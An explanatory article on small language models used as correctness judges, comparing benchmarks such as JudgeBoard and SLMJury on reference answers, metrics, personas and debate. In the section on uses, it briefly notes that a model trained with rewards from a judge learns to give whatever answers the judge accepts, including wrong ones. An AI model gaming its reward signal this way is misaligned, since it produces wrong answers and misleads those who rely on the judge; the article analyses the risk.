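# Small language models as judges of whether answers are correct, without task-specific labels

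## What it means for a small model to judge an answer without labels

Language models can both write answers and grade them. A researcher gives a model a question and another model's answer, and asks whether the answer is correct. The reply is often a single word. The model that grades is called the judge, or in many papers the verifier, and the model that answers is called the solver. Early work mostly used large commercial models as judges. Researchers have since turned to small language models, with roughly half a billion to 14 billion parameters (the numeric weights a model learns in training). Such a model can run on one graphics processor. It is much less clear whether its verdicts are accurate on a subject where no person has checked any answers.

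### A prompt and a verdict

The instructions to a judge are short. *JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of small judges, introduces a question and an answer with explanations, then states the task: "Your job is to tell whether the provided answer is correct or not." The judge gives its evaluation and must end with "My Judgement:" followed by "correct" or "wrong", so that a program can extract the verdict.

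In reference-free judging, a model decides whether an answer is correct from only the question and the solver's answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of school word problems that can illustrate the task. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets 6. Suppose a solver fails to convert dozens to cookies, divides 8 by 16 and reports half a cookie. The judge should reply "wrong", which requires it to detect the missing step or do the calculation itself. In reference-based judging, the prompt would also include the known answer, 6, called the reference answer, and the judge would only have to see that 6 and one half differ.

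"Correct" here nearly always refers to the final answer. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), a second benchmark of small judges, tells the judge to ignore the reasoning steps. Cobbe and colleagues also labelled solutions by their final answer, and warned that some reach the right number by flawed reasoning.

### What people use the verdicts for

The most familiar use of a small judge is scoring benchmarks. A program can compare two numbers, but one that matches strings will mark "Rothbard" wrong when the answer key has "Murray Newton Rothbard". A model can recognize that both names refer to the same person. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as this kind of judge. They were training models to attach higher confidence to their right answers than to their wrong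 ones, so that a user could keep the confident answers and send the rest to a person. To test each version of the model, they had the judge grade nearly 8,000 answers from four question sets: TriviaQA and SimpleQA (facts), CommonsenseQA, and GPQA (expert-written science questions). The judge was given the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, and replied YES or NO. Luo and colleagues withheld the tested model's reasoning so that it could not sway the verdict.

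They then had two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, grade the same answers. Their measure is the average error rate as answers are added from most to least confident, so lower is better. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, their method scored 0.46 and its nearest rival 0.50. The scores were 0.56 and 0.58 with the 32-billion-parameter judge, and 0.59 and 0.60 with gpt-oss-20b. The methods ranked the same under every judge, though the lead shrank from 0.04 to 0.01. Error rates were about 0.1 higher with the larger judges, on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that the small judge had marked correct some answers that the larger ones marked wrong. Someone who only wanted to know which method was best would therefore lose little by using the small judge, but its error rates may be too low. The disagreement among the three judges doesn't show which of them is right.

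A judge can also be used to choose among several answers to the same question. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each problem, scored them with a verifier, and returned the one with the highest score. With their 6-billion-parameter verifier, drawing more samples improved results up to about 400 per problem and worsened them beyond that. They attribute the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which a wide enough search will find.

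A judge's mistakes also matter in training. Reinforcement learning uses rewards to strengthen a model's good answers, so if a judge assigns the rewards, the model learns to give whatever answers the judge accepts, including wrong ones. Luo and colleagues based their rewards on string matching and a program that checks mathematical expressions, rather than on their judge. They list the need for such automatic checks as a limitation, because it excludes open-ended writing. A dependable model judge would remove that limitation. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), describes judges as a scalable source of supervision for alignment, retrieval and reasoning.

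The remaining use is monitoring, in which an operator runs a judge over a deployed system's answers and passes the doubtful ones to a person. The operator has no answer key, because the system would not be needed if one existed.

### Three meanings of "without labels"

A label is a record, made by a person or a trusted program, of whether a particular answer is right. When a paper describes a judge, "without task-specific labels" may mean any of three things.

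"Without labels" may mean that the judge has not been trained on labelled answers from the task. A general-purpose model used without further training meets this condition, but the verifiers of Cobbe and colleagues do not, because they were trained on 100 labelled solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems. Some cases are less clear because labels can also enter through the prompt. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models assess their own answers after seeing up to 20 examples from the same test. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, but someone has to work through those examples first.

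Judging without labels may also mean that the model is given no reference answer when it judges. This definition reverses which of the two studies qualifies. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues fits because, once trained, it is given only the problem and a candidate solution. The judge of Luo and colleagues had no special training, but it doesn't fit because it is given the answer key every time.

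It may also mean that there are no calibration labels, a small set of human-checked answers from the task used to measure how often the judge errs or to help adjust it. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) had both a reference and human labels. Its judge, M-Prometheus-14B, is a version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fine-tuned for judging in many languages. Comparison with the human labels showed that, surprisingly, the judge under-credited the free-text answers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, its own parent model, more than those of any other solver. Without the human labels, this bias would have carried over into the results.

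A study can satisfy one of these conditions and fail the other two, and the following sections list which labels each judge had. Bi and colleagues point out that measuring a judge's quality requires correct answers to compare its judgments with, even when the judge never sees them. Every accuracy figure for a "label-free" judge therefore comes from a task that had labels, and anyone who uses the judge on a task without labels is assuming that its error rates carry over.

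### How to measure a judge

Suppose a solver answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The judge accepts nine in ten of the correct answers but rejects only half of the wrong ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Answer is wrong | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, 54 out of 60, or 90%. The true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, 20 out of 40, or 50%; *JudgeBoard* calls this "student wrong" accuracy. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, 54 plus 20 out of 100, or 74%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, 70%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, 54 out of 74, or 73%.

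An accuracy of 74% is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that accepts every answer would score 60% on both accuracy and precision. That judge's balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as a coin toss, so careful studies report balanced accuracy or give the two rates separately. The verifier gain is the judge's precision minus the solver's own accuracy, here 73 − 60 = 13 percentage points. It matters in experiments that pair many solvers with many judges.

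Accuracy and precision also change with the solver, even if the judge stays the same. With the judge's rates still at 0.9 and 0.5, if the solver gets 90 of 100 questions right, accuracy is 86% and precision is 94%. If it gets only 20 right, accuracy is 58% and precision is 31%, so more than two thirds of the accepted answers are wrong. Balanced accuracy is 70% in both cases, though in practice the two rates can also shift with the subject and the solver. With a reference answer in view, M-Prometheus-14B reached a balanced accuracy of 77.4% on a pilot of 1,440 answers, and the 7-billion-parameter version reached 72.1%.

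The judge called 20 wrong answers correct, a tendency known as over-acceptance. In monitoring, each of these errors reaches a user. But a researcher who only wants to rank two methods can tolerate them if they affect both methods equally.

Some judges return a number, such as the probability that the answer is correct, instead of a word. The usual measure for these judges is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge that scores every answer above 0.9 can have an excellent AUROC and still accept every answer at a cut-off of 0.5. Finding a better cut-off generally requires calibration labels.

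### From trained verifiers to general judges

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern of training a separate model to score solutions. They reported that adding this verifier improved results about as much as making the solver 30 times larger. A year later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model, without special training, to propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true, which they called P(True). Across models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, most measures of performance improved with size, although models tended to overestimate how plausible their own answers were. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues introduced the general-purpose judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, work that Laddha and colleagues credit with establishing GPT-4 as a stand-in for human evaluators. Such judges mostly rated quality and preference, often by comparing two responses,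 which is a broader task than deciding whether one answer is correct.

### Why small judges, and whether checking is easier than solving

Cost is the most obvious reason to want a small judge. Laddha and colleagues give the cost of judging N answers with a commercial model as N × (αB_in + βB), where α and β are the prices of an input and an output token (a word or piece of a word), B_in is the length of the prompt, and B is the maximum length of the judge's output. They estimate that this cost becomes a bottleneck at around 10,000 answers, which a training run can easily exceed. The cost also depends on the length of the verdict, which they limited for their own judges to 10 tokens in one condition and 8,192 in another. According to *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), having a judge write out a reply costs ten to a hundred times as much as having a model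 only read the answer once.

Small open models also give their users more control than commercial ones. Using a commercial judge means sending the questions and answers to another company's computers, which rules it out for some medical or legal material. The company may also replace the model without notice, which can make a grade from March impossible to reproduce in June. Waiting for replies over a network takes time as well. Running a small open model locally avoids these problems and requires fairly modest hardware. Laddha and colleagues ran judges of up to 4 billion parameters on a single 32-gigabyte GPU and split the larger ones across two.

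Judging without labels works only if a small model can recognise a right answer, possibly one that it could not have found itself. Cobbe and colleagues assumed that it can, calling verification "a simpler task than generation in general". This is true of some problems, such as factorisation, where anyone can multiply two numbers to confirm an answer that took hours to find. But checking the answer to the cookie problem more or less means working it out again. Checking may be no easier than answering when the question is factual, because reasoning about who founded a journal cannot replace knowing who did. In tests by Luo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, before any special training, was right on only about 14% of SimpleQA questions even in the half where it was most confident. A judge of similar size could grade those answers because it had the answer key, and would probably have known little more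 than the solver without it.

Early experiments are encouraging, but each has a caveat for small, untrained judges. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, and that verification still worked well when the verifier was much smaller than the solver. But they suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics that separated one particular solver's good and bad solutions. It could learn such heuristics from hundreds of thousands of labels, which an untrained judge doesn't have. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that verification improves faster than generation as models grow, which is less clearly encouraging for small judges than for large ones. *Cross-Model Disagreement* describes P(True) as unreliable on smaller models.

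Bi and colleagues compared solving and judging directly on MATH, a set of competition problems, and found that models which solve well also tend to judge well. Models from the Qwen3 family scored higher as judges than as solvers, while Gemma 3 and Phi-4 scored slightly lower. The comparison favors judging because half of the answers shown to the judges were correct, so random guessing would score 50% at judging but far less at solving.

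## Benchmark comparisons of small judges, with and without the correct answer in view

Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, looked like a much better judge in the SLMJury benchmark than in JudgeBoard. In SLMJury, it came first among 16 small judges, with an accuracy of 89.55%. In JudgeBoard, it accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers to a set of algebra problems. Much of the difference is probably because only SLMJury shows the judge the correct answer, but the two benchmarks also used different solvers, questions and mixes of right and wrong answers.

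### JudgeBoard: the question and the answer alone

Bi and colleagues released JudgeBoard in November 2025 and published it at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. The judges were general-purpose open models with no extra training, reference answers or calibration labels. The answers they judged came from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 for easier sets such as GSM8K and GPT-4o-mini for harder ones such as MATH. For three subjects in MATH, Bi and colleagues kept equal or nearly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, about 93 of each in algebra, 87 in counting and probability, and 63 in number theory.

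The table gives each judge's accuracy, followed by its true negative rate (the share of wrong answers it rejected), both in percent.

| Judge | Algebra | Number theory | Counting and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 / 3 | 53 / 3 | 54 / 7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 / 28 | 74 / 49 | 74 / 54 |
| Gemma3-12B | 67 / 37 | 79 / 57 | 76 / 57 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 67 / 34 | 71 / 41 | 71 / 43 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67 / 34 | 69 / 37 | 71 / 51 |
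| Qwen3-32B | 76 / 52 | 88 / 78 | 89 / 78 |

When half the answers are right, accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates. The algebra column therefore implies that every judge in the table accepted nearly all of the correct answers, and that the judges differed almost entirely in how many wrong answers they rejected. Llama-3.2-3B rejected 3 of 93 wrong answers, and its 52% accuracy is about what it would have scored by replying "correct" every time. Even Qwen3-32B, which is too large to count as a small model here, missed almost half of the wrong algebra answers.

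Larger models generally did better, with some exceptions. Qwen3-8B scored 57% on algebra and rejected 13% of the wrong answers, both lower than Qwen3-4B's results. Mixtral-8x22B, a much larger but older model, scored 56% and rejected 10%, so a recent 4-billion-parameter judge can evidently be more useful than an old one many times its size.

On easier questions, small judges did nearly as well as large ones. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 90% and rejected 84% of the wrong answers, against 91% and 87% for Qwen3-32B. Both did far worse on GSM-Plus, which alters GSM8K problems by, for example, changing the numbers or replacing whole numbers with fractions. Qwen3-4B rejected only 27% of the wrong answers on GSM-Plus, and Qwen3-32B rejected 36%. The judges may have seen the original problems in training, but Bi and colleagues did not test this. The GSM-Plus figures are based on only 44 wrong answers.

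### The judge that always says yes

On MATH, a judge that accepts everything scores about 50%, so the failure is easy to spot. It is much harder to see on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. Gemma3-4B had an accuracy of 81% there, which looks respectable. It accepted 98% of the correct answers but rejected only 7% of the wrong ones. If w is the share of answers that were wrong, then

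0.98 × (1 − w) + 0.07 × w = 0.81

and w comes to about 0.19. Roughly a fifth of the answers were wrong, so a judge that always said yes would have scored about 81% as well. The same calculation for the other judges gives values of w between 0.17 and 0.22. (The appendix to JudgeBoard lists 28 wrong and 68 correct answers for ARC-Challenge, but with that mix Gemma3-4B would have scored 71%. A total of about 150 answers, 28 of them wrong, fits the published rates.)

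The top judge, Gemma3-27B, reached 88% accuracy, only seven percentage points above that baseline, which requires no judging. Accuracy can also rank judges in the wrong order. Llama-3.1-8B scored 78%, less than Gemma3-4B, although it rejected 39% of the wrong answers. Llama would be the better choice for catching errors, provided the user could tolerate its also rejecting 12% of the correct answers.

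When most answers are wrong, the baseline to beat is a judge that always says no. In the discrete mathematics part of OmniMATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, the solver got 19 questions right and 140 wrong. Always saying no would score 88%, and none of the real judges came close. Gemma3-12B did well, with 75%. It rejected 77% of the wrong answers and accepted 58% of the right ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 68%. Phi-4 scored 38%, with a balanced accuracy of about 58%. The gap between the two models is 37 points in accuracy but only about 10 in balanced accuracy, because Phi-4 tends to accept answers, which lowers its accuracy sharply on a set with so few correct ones.

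The judges did worst on GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions. Phi-4 rejected 3% of the wrong biology answers and none of the 62 wrong physics answers. Its physics accuracy was 37%, almost exactly the share of answers that were right. Larger models did no better, and Llama-3.3-70B accepted every wrong answer in biology and chemistry. Bi and colleagues observe that judges which perform poorly overall tend to agree with the solver whether or not it is right. On questions this hard, acceptance by most of these judges is almost no evidence that an answer is correct.

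JudgeBoard also ranks judges by Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. Two judges assess the same answer, and one wins if its verdict is right and the other's is wrong. Before each comparison, judge i has an expected score of E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)), where R_i and R_j are the two judges' ratings. Its rating then changes by 10 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. This is meant to give more credit for getting difficult cases right, but on the harder sets the ratings can conflict with accuracy. On OmniMATH algebra, Llama-3.2-3B has a slightly higher rating than Gemma3-12B, 1030 against 1022, even though its accuracy is 28% against 65%. The two error rates are a safer guide, since Bi and colleagues warn that the ratings can shift disproportionately when the solver gave few correct answers.

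### SLMJury: comparing an answer with the key

Laddha and colleagues released SLMJury in June 2026. They tested 16 judges with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, from four model families (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Phi-4). Two solvers, Qwen2.5-32B and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, each answered 32,412 questions from eight datasets, so each judge gave 64,824 verdicts in each configuration, a far larger test than JudgeBoard's. The datasets cover mathematics (GSM8K, GSM-Plus and MATH), science (the easy and challenging parts of ARC) and what Laddha and colleagues call general reasoning (HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA). In HellaSwag the solver has to identify the most likely continuation of a passage, and in WinoGrande it has to identify what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. TruthfulQA's questions target popular misconceptions.

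As in JudgeBoard, nobody trained the judges for the task or calibrated them on labelled examples. But the prompt contained the correct answer, along with an instruction to "compare the student's answer to the ground truth and determine correctness." Phi-4's score of 89.55% therefore doesn't measure how accurately a small model judges answers without a reference. The paper's method section explains the setup, and its limitations describe judging without a reference as "a distinct, harder task" left for future work. However, the title and abstract don't mention the reference answer, and Laddha and colleagues list the 89.55% on the project's public page without explaining what the judge was given.

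Phi-4 achieved that figure with verdicts of at most 10 tokens. Qwen3-14B was almost level at 89.51%, and Phi-4-mini, with only 3.8 billion parameters, reached 88.22%. The solvers' published accuracies imply that a judge that always said yes would have scored about 68%. The leading judges scored well above that, but some of the smallest did not. Llama-3.2-1B scored 43% with short verdicts and 66% with long ones. GSM-Plus and HellaSwag supply nearly two thirds of the questions, so the overall ranking depends heavily on those two sets.

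When a judge can see the correct answer (the reference), much of its work is matching. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a lightweight encoder, which classifies text instead of writing it, that was about as accurate as the best language-model judges when both had the reference. The encoder took about 200 milliseconds per answer on a laptop processor. It needed labelled examples for training, but it scored 98.6% on TruthfulQA, which was not one of its training tasks. Because the encoder does this well without writing out any reasoning, judging with a reference probably doesn't require much ability to solve the problem.

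That makes it puzzling that the best judges in SLMJury scored 92% to 99% on mathematics but only about 80% on HellaSwag. Laddha and colleagues explain that HellaSwag requires common sense, but the judge already had the correct letter and only needed to check whether the solver had chosen it. The scores are also suspiciously similar. Phi-4, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B all scored between 79.3% and 79.6% with short verdicts, and the best reasoning models reached 79.7% with long ones. On ARC-Easy, the same three judges all scored within 0.2 points of 88% with short verdicts.

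Different models rarely reach the same maximum score by chance. They may share a weakness, or some of the labels may be wrong. Laddha and colleagues labelled the solvers' answers with a program that searched each response for a final letter or number and compared it with the key. They report that the program found an answer at least 99% of the time for 13 of the 16 combinations of solver and dataset, but not how often it found the solver's actual final answer. If it sometimes took the wrong letter from a long response, it would have counted a judge's correct verdict as an error, and the best judges would be better at matching answers to the key than their scores suggest.

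### Short verdicts and long ones

Laddha and colleagues ran 13 of the judges twice, with a limit of 10 tokens (enough for one word) and with a limit of 8,192 (enough for a long chain of reasoning). The other three always reason at length, so they could not finish in 10 tokens. The overall averages changed little for most of the stronger judges, because gains on some subjects cancelled losses on others. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over the three datasets in each domain.

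| Judge | Mathematics, 10 tokens | Mathematics, 8,192 tokens | General, 10 tokens | General, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.6 | 88.3 | 79.6 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.6 | 94.1 | 74.8 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.9 | 94.4 | 58.7 | 80.5 |
| Phi-4 | 95.9 | 93.3 | 86.5 | 85.8 |
| Always yes | 74 | 74 | 65 | 65 |

Eight of the 13 judges did better with short verdicts on mathematics, and eight did better with long ones on general reasoning. Llama-3.2-3B did the opposite in both domains. Some individual changes were large. When allowed to reason, Qwen3-4B rose from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, while Qwen2.5-3B fell from 91% to 80% on MATH. Laddha and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B's extra errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. The judge followed the solver's steps and agreed with them, despite instructions to look only at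 the final answer.

The format of the verdict can greatly affect a judge's accuracy. When limited to 10 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 95.9% on mathematics to 58.7% on general reasoning. It scored below the always-yes baseline on all three general datasets, which means it rejected more correct answers than wrong ones. Laddha and colleagues suspect that the Qwen 2.5 models were trained on too much mathematics. But most of the drop disappears when the judge has room to write, so the model was able to make the comparison, though not reliably in one word.

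Short verdicts also take little compute. Laddha and colleagues put the reduction at nearly 800-fold, the ratio of 8,192 to 10 tokens. That assumes a judge uses its entire token allowance and that processing the prompt takes almost no compute, so the real reduction will usually be smaller.

The advice about mathematics may not apply when the judge has no reference answer. Long reasoning mostly adds chances for error when the judge can see the correct answer, but without that answer the judge may have to do the calculation itself. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared Qwen3 judges with and without explicit reasoning on a test that includes a category of reasoning tasks. Both modes gave the right verdict on 79.9% of those items, only the reasoning mode did on 16.6%, and only the direct mode did on 1.7%. JudgeBoard's results are less clear, since switching on reasoning raised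 Qwen3-8B from 63% to 69% in number theory but lowered Qwen3-4B from 74% to 70%. However, even JudgeBoard's "non-reasoning" judges could write an evaluation before giving a verdict.

An operator could run a judge with and without reasoning on a sample and choose between the two modes case by case. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) reports that the potential gain from this choice is largest for small judges and shrinks as models grow, because larger judges already do well without reasoning. However, checking which mode is better on a new task requires labels.

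### Instructions that change the judge's character

Laddha and colleagues also tested whether changing a judge's instructions could change its verdicts. They gave five of the judges six personas, including a strict academic reviewer, a lenient teacher who awards partial credit, and an auditor who looks for unsupported claims. Most of the personas require something other than simply comparing the answer with the key, so an ideal judge would ignore them and remain as accurate as before.

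With 10-token verdicts, Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by only 0.08 points across the six personas, and Phi-4's varied by 0.55. Llama-3.1-8B was more sensitive to the persona. The lenient teacher lowered its accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, because it began to accept wrong answers with plausible reasoning. The strict reviewer made Phi-4-mini reject more correct answers when it had enough tokens to reason, which lowered its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%. With 10 tokens, the same persona lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by only 1.4 points.

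All six personas also improved Qwen3-4B's short verdicts. A persona focused on logic raised its accuracy from 87.6% to 89.7%, slightly above the 89.55% of Phi-4, the top model on the leaderboard. That 2.1-point gain is larger than the 1.3-point gap between first and fifth place, so changing the system prompt can evidently matter more than the choice among the leading models.

The best judges may also be steady partly because they can see the reference answer. A judge told to be a lenient teacher and one told to be a strict reviewer can easily agree on whether two numbers match. Without the reference answer, they would have to decide how much to trust a solution, and the instruction could affect that decision more. SLMJury did not test judges without a reference answer.

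### A good marker is not always a good critic

The ranking changed when Laddha and colleagues asked the judges for a score from 1 to 5 instead of a verdict. One test, SummEval, consists of 1,600 news summaries that human experts had already scored. The other, MT-Bench, consists of 80 two-turn conversations, for which two much larger models supplied the comparison scores. Laddha and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the items in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

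Phi-4 agreed best with the human experts on SummEval, with a correlation of 0.52, but came ninth on MT-Bench with 0.21. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 further trained in long reasoning, came fifth at marking answers and first on MT-Bench with 0.57. Across all the judges, accuracy at marking answers correlated strongly with agreement on SummEval (0.84) and less strongly with agreement on MT-Bench (0.61).

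Laddha and colleagues conclude that marking and scoring draw on different abilities. That seems likely, but the reversal occurs on the test that has only 80 questions and uses larger language models' scores as the standard. A reasoning model could do well there partly because it scores conversations the way those models do. The reversal is much smaller on SummEval, which has human scores and 20 times as many items.

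### Votes and debates

The two studies' results differ most clearly on whether several small judges are better than one. Bi and colleagues gave three copies of a model the profiles "deductive reasoner", "logical thinker" and "robust reasoner". Each copy judged the answer and explained its verdict. The copies then read one another's evaluations and could revise their own, and the majority decided. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a single judge and of the debating group.

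| Model | Algebra | Number theory | Counting and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64 → 76 | 74 → 90 | 74 → 84 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67 → 78 | 69 → 94 | 71 → 91 |
| Gemma3-12B | 67 → 70 | 79 → 72 | 76 → 72 |
| Phi-4 | 67 → 64 | 71 → 67 | 71 → 73 |

The Qwen3 models show large gains. Qwen3-14B's group rejected 59% of the wrong algebra answers, up from 34%. On average, it slightly outscored a single Qwen3-30B-A3B, the best judge in the original comparison. Gemma3-12B and Phi-4 each gained accuracy in one subject and lost it in the other two. Bi and colleagues attribute this to greater sensitivity to prompts.

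In SLMJury, neither voting nor debate was worthwhile. Laddha and colleagues formed all ten possible panels of three from their five best judges and took the majority verdict. The best panel scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above Phi-4 alone, and took three times the computation. The leading judges made mostly the same mistakes, and voting can only remove errors that the judges don't share. Some of these apparent mistakes may also be errors in the labels, which no panel could have fixed.

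Debate lowered accuracy in tests by Laddha and colleagues. Three agents gave verdicts, and if they disagreed, they criticized one another's reasoning and revised their own for up to five rounds. Some groups combined three different models, and others used one model at three settings of temperature, which controls how random its output is. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.0%, while a single copy scored 87.8%. The best group of different models scored 3.3 points below its strongest member. When the Qwen3-4B agents disagreed at the start, the others persuaded a correct agent to change its verdict in 35% to 40% of cases.

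Debate raised Qwen3-4B's algebra score by 12 points in JudgeBoard but lowered its score by 0.8 points in SLMJury, so the choice of model can't explain why the two studies differ. The simplest explanation is that a judge that starts at 64% has many more errors to correct than one that starts near 88%, which may already be at the limit set by the labels. But room for improvement can't fully explain the results, because some judges with low starting scores also got worse. Three copies of Llama-3.2-1B fell from 65.5% to 63.0% in SLMJury, and Phi-4 fell from 67% on algebra in JudgeBoard.

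Having the reference answer probably also affects whether debate helps. Without it, three copies of a judge that check a solution in different ways may find an error that one would miss, and a copy that finds the error can point the others to the faulty step. With the reference, a judge mainly has to compare two answers. If it has done so correctly, it gains nothing from discussion and may be talked out of its verdict. This explanation fits the results for Qwen3-4B, but no experiment has compared the same debate with and without the reference.

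The protocols also differed. Bi and colleagues gave each copy its own way of reasoning and told it that the other evaluations were only for reference. Laddha and colleagues gave every agent the same instructions and asked it to defend its verdict or correct it. They note that their result applies to their protocol and that other ways of combining verdicts may behave differently. They also tested debate only with models of up to 4 billion parameters, so SLMJury has no debate results to compare with those for Qwen3-14B.

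Debate may not have produced the gains in JudgeBoard. Bi and colleagues compared their groups with single judges, so the improvement could have come from the profiles, the discussion or the final vote. *Debate or Vote* (2025) tried to separate these effects in models that answered questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, a simple majority vote raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 72.1% to 76.9%, and voting accounted for most of the gains usually credited to debate. If the same holds for judging, a vote among three independent verdicts might give most of JudgeBoard's improvement with less computation.

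### Why the gap does not measure the reference

Subtracting one leaderboard's accuracies from the other's could mislead, even though SLMJury and JudgeBoard share four datasets and several judges. The table gives the accuracies in percent. SLMJury's figures are for 10-token verdicts, and JudgeBoard's MATH figures cover only algebra.

| | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
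| Always yes, JudgeBoard | 50 | 50 | 50 | 81 |
| Always yes, SLMJury | 89 | 70 | 63 | 81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, JudgeBoard | 65 | 51 | 52 | 65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SLMJury | 94 | 84 | 75 | 84 |
| Qwen3-4B, JudgeBoard | 90 | 64 | 64 | 84 |
| Qwen3-4B, SLMJury | 98 | 98 | 94 | 84 |
| Phi-4, JudgeBoard | 90 | 62 | 67 | 85 |
| Phi-4, SLMJury | 98 | 97 | 92 | 88 |

On MATH problems, Phi-4 scored 67% without the reference in JudgeBoard and 92% with it in SLMJury. Part of this 25-point gap is because SLMJury had a larger share of correct answers, 63% compared with about half of JudgeBoard's algebra answers. In JudgeBoard, Phi-4 accepted about 99% of the correct algebra answers and rejected 34% of the wrong ones. At those rates, its accuracy on SLMJury's mix would have been 0.63 × 0.99 + 0.37 × 0.34, or about 75%. The difference in mix therefore accounts for about 8 of the 25 points.

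The remaining difference still doesn't cleanly measure the benefit of seeing the correct answer. JudgeBoard's algebra problems were the hardest to judge of its three MATH subjects, while SLMJury's MATH questions cover seven subjects. GPT-4o-mini may make subtler mistakes than Llama-3.1-8B, which would make its wrong answers harder to catch. The prompts and the length of the verdicts also differed. On ARC-Challenge, where the two baselines happen to match, the apparent benefit is 19 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 3 for Phi-4 and none for Qwen3-4B. The stronger judges could already be good enough at grade-school science that the answer key helps them little, or faulty labels or one-word verdicts could have lowered their scores in SLMJury.

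Separating these possibilities requires having the same judge mark the same answers with and without the answer key. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) reports such a test on questions about solar-cell research. Qwen3-14B's agreement with the true labels fell from 88.4% with the key to 55.2% without it.

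## Experiments that add, remove or falsify the reference answer

When an experiment changes only the reference, as the test by Han and colleagues did, that change must be the cause of any difference in the verdicts beyond random variation. Other researchers have used this design to compare kinds of reference, including false ones and ones written by the judge.

### Expert references and questions the judge cannot answer

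For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers for a benchmark named BFF-Bench. Each question took about an hour to write and check. One is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a set of accounts under the accounting standard IFRS 16. Krumdick and colleagues also added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for these, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or had invalid reasoning, so Krumdick and colleagues corrected them first.

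Six models, from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions, and each of the 1,200 answers received three human marks. These marks form the VERDICTS dataset. Krumdick and colleagues left out the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear consensus.

Five of the six models then acted as judges. (Gemma 2 2B could not keep to the required format.) Each one marked the same answers with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the expert's answer. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

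κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the judge and the experts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each replies "correct". Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The table separates the questions that each judge answered correctly itself from those it got wrong.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference / own / expert | Answered wrongly: no reference / own / expert |
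|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 / 0.37 / 0.54 | 0.08 / 0.21 / 0.56 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.48 / 0.47 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.61 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.13 / 0.23 / 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 / 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.16 / 0.13 / 0.81 |

Without a reference, all four judges were close to chance on questions they could not answer. Giving them the expert's answer raised agreement to between 0.56 and 0.81 on the same questions, so the low scores were mostly due to the missing answer rather than the greater difficulty of these questions.

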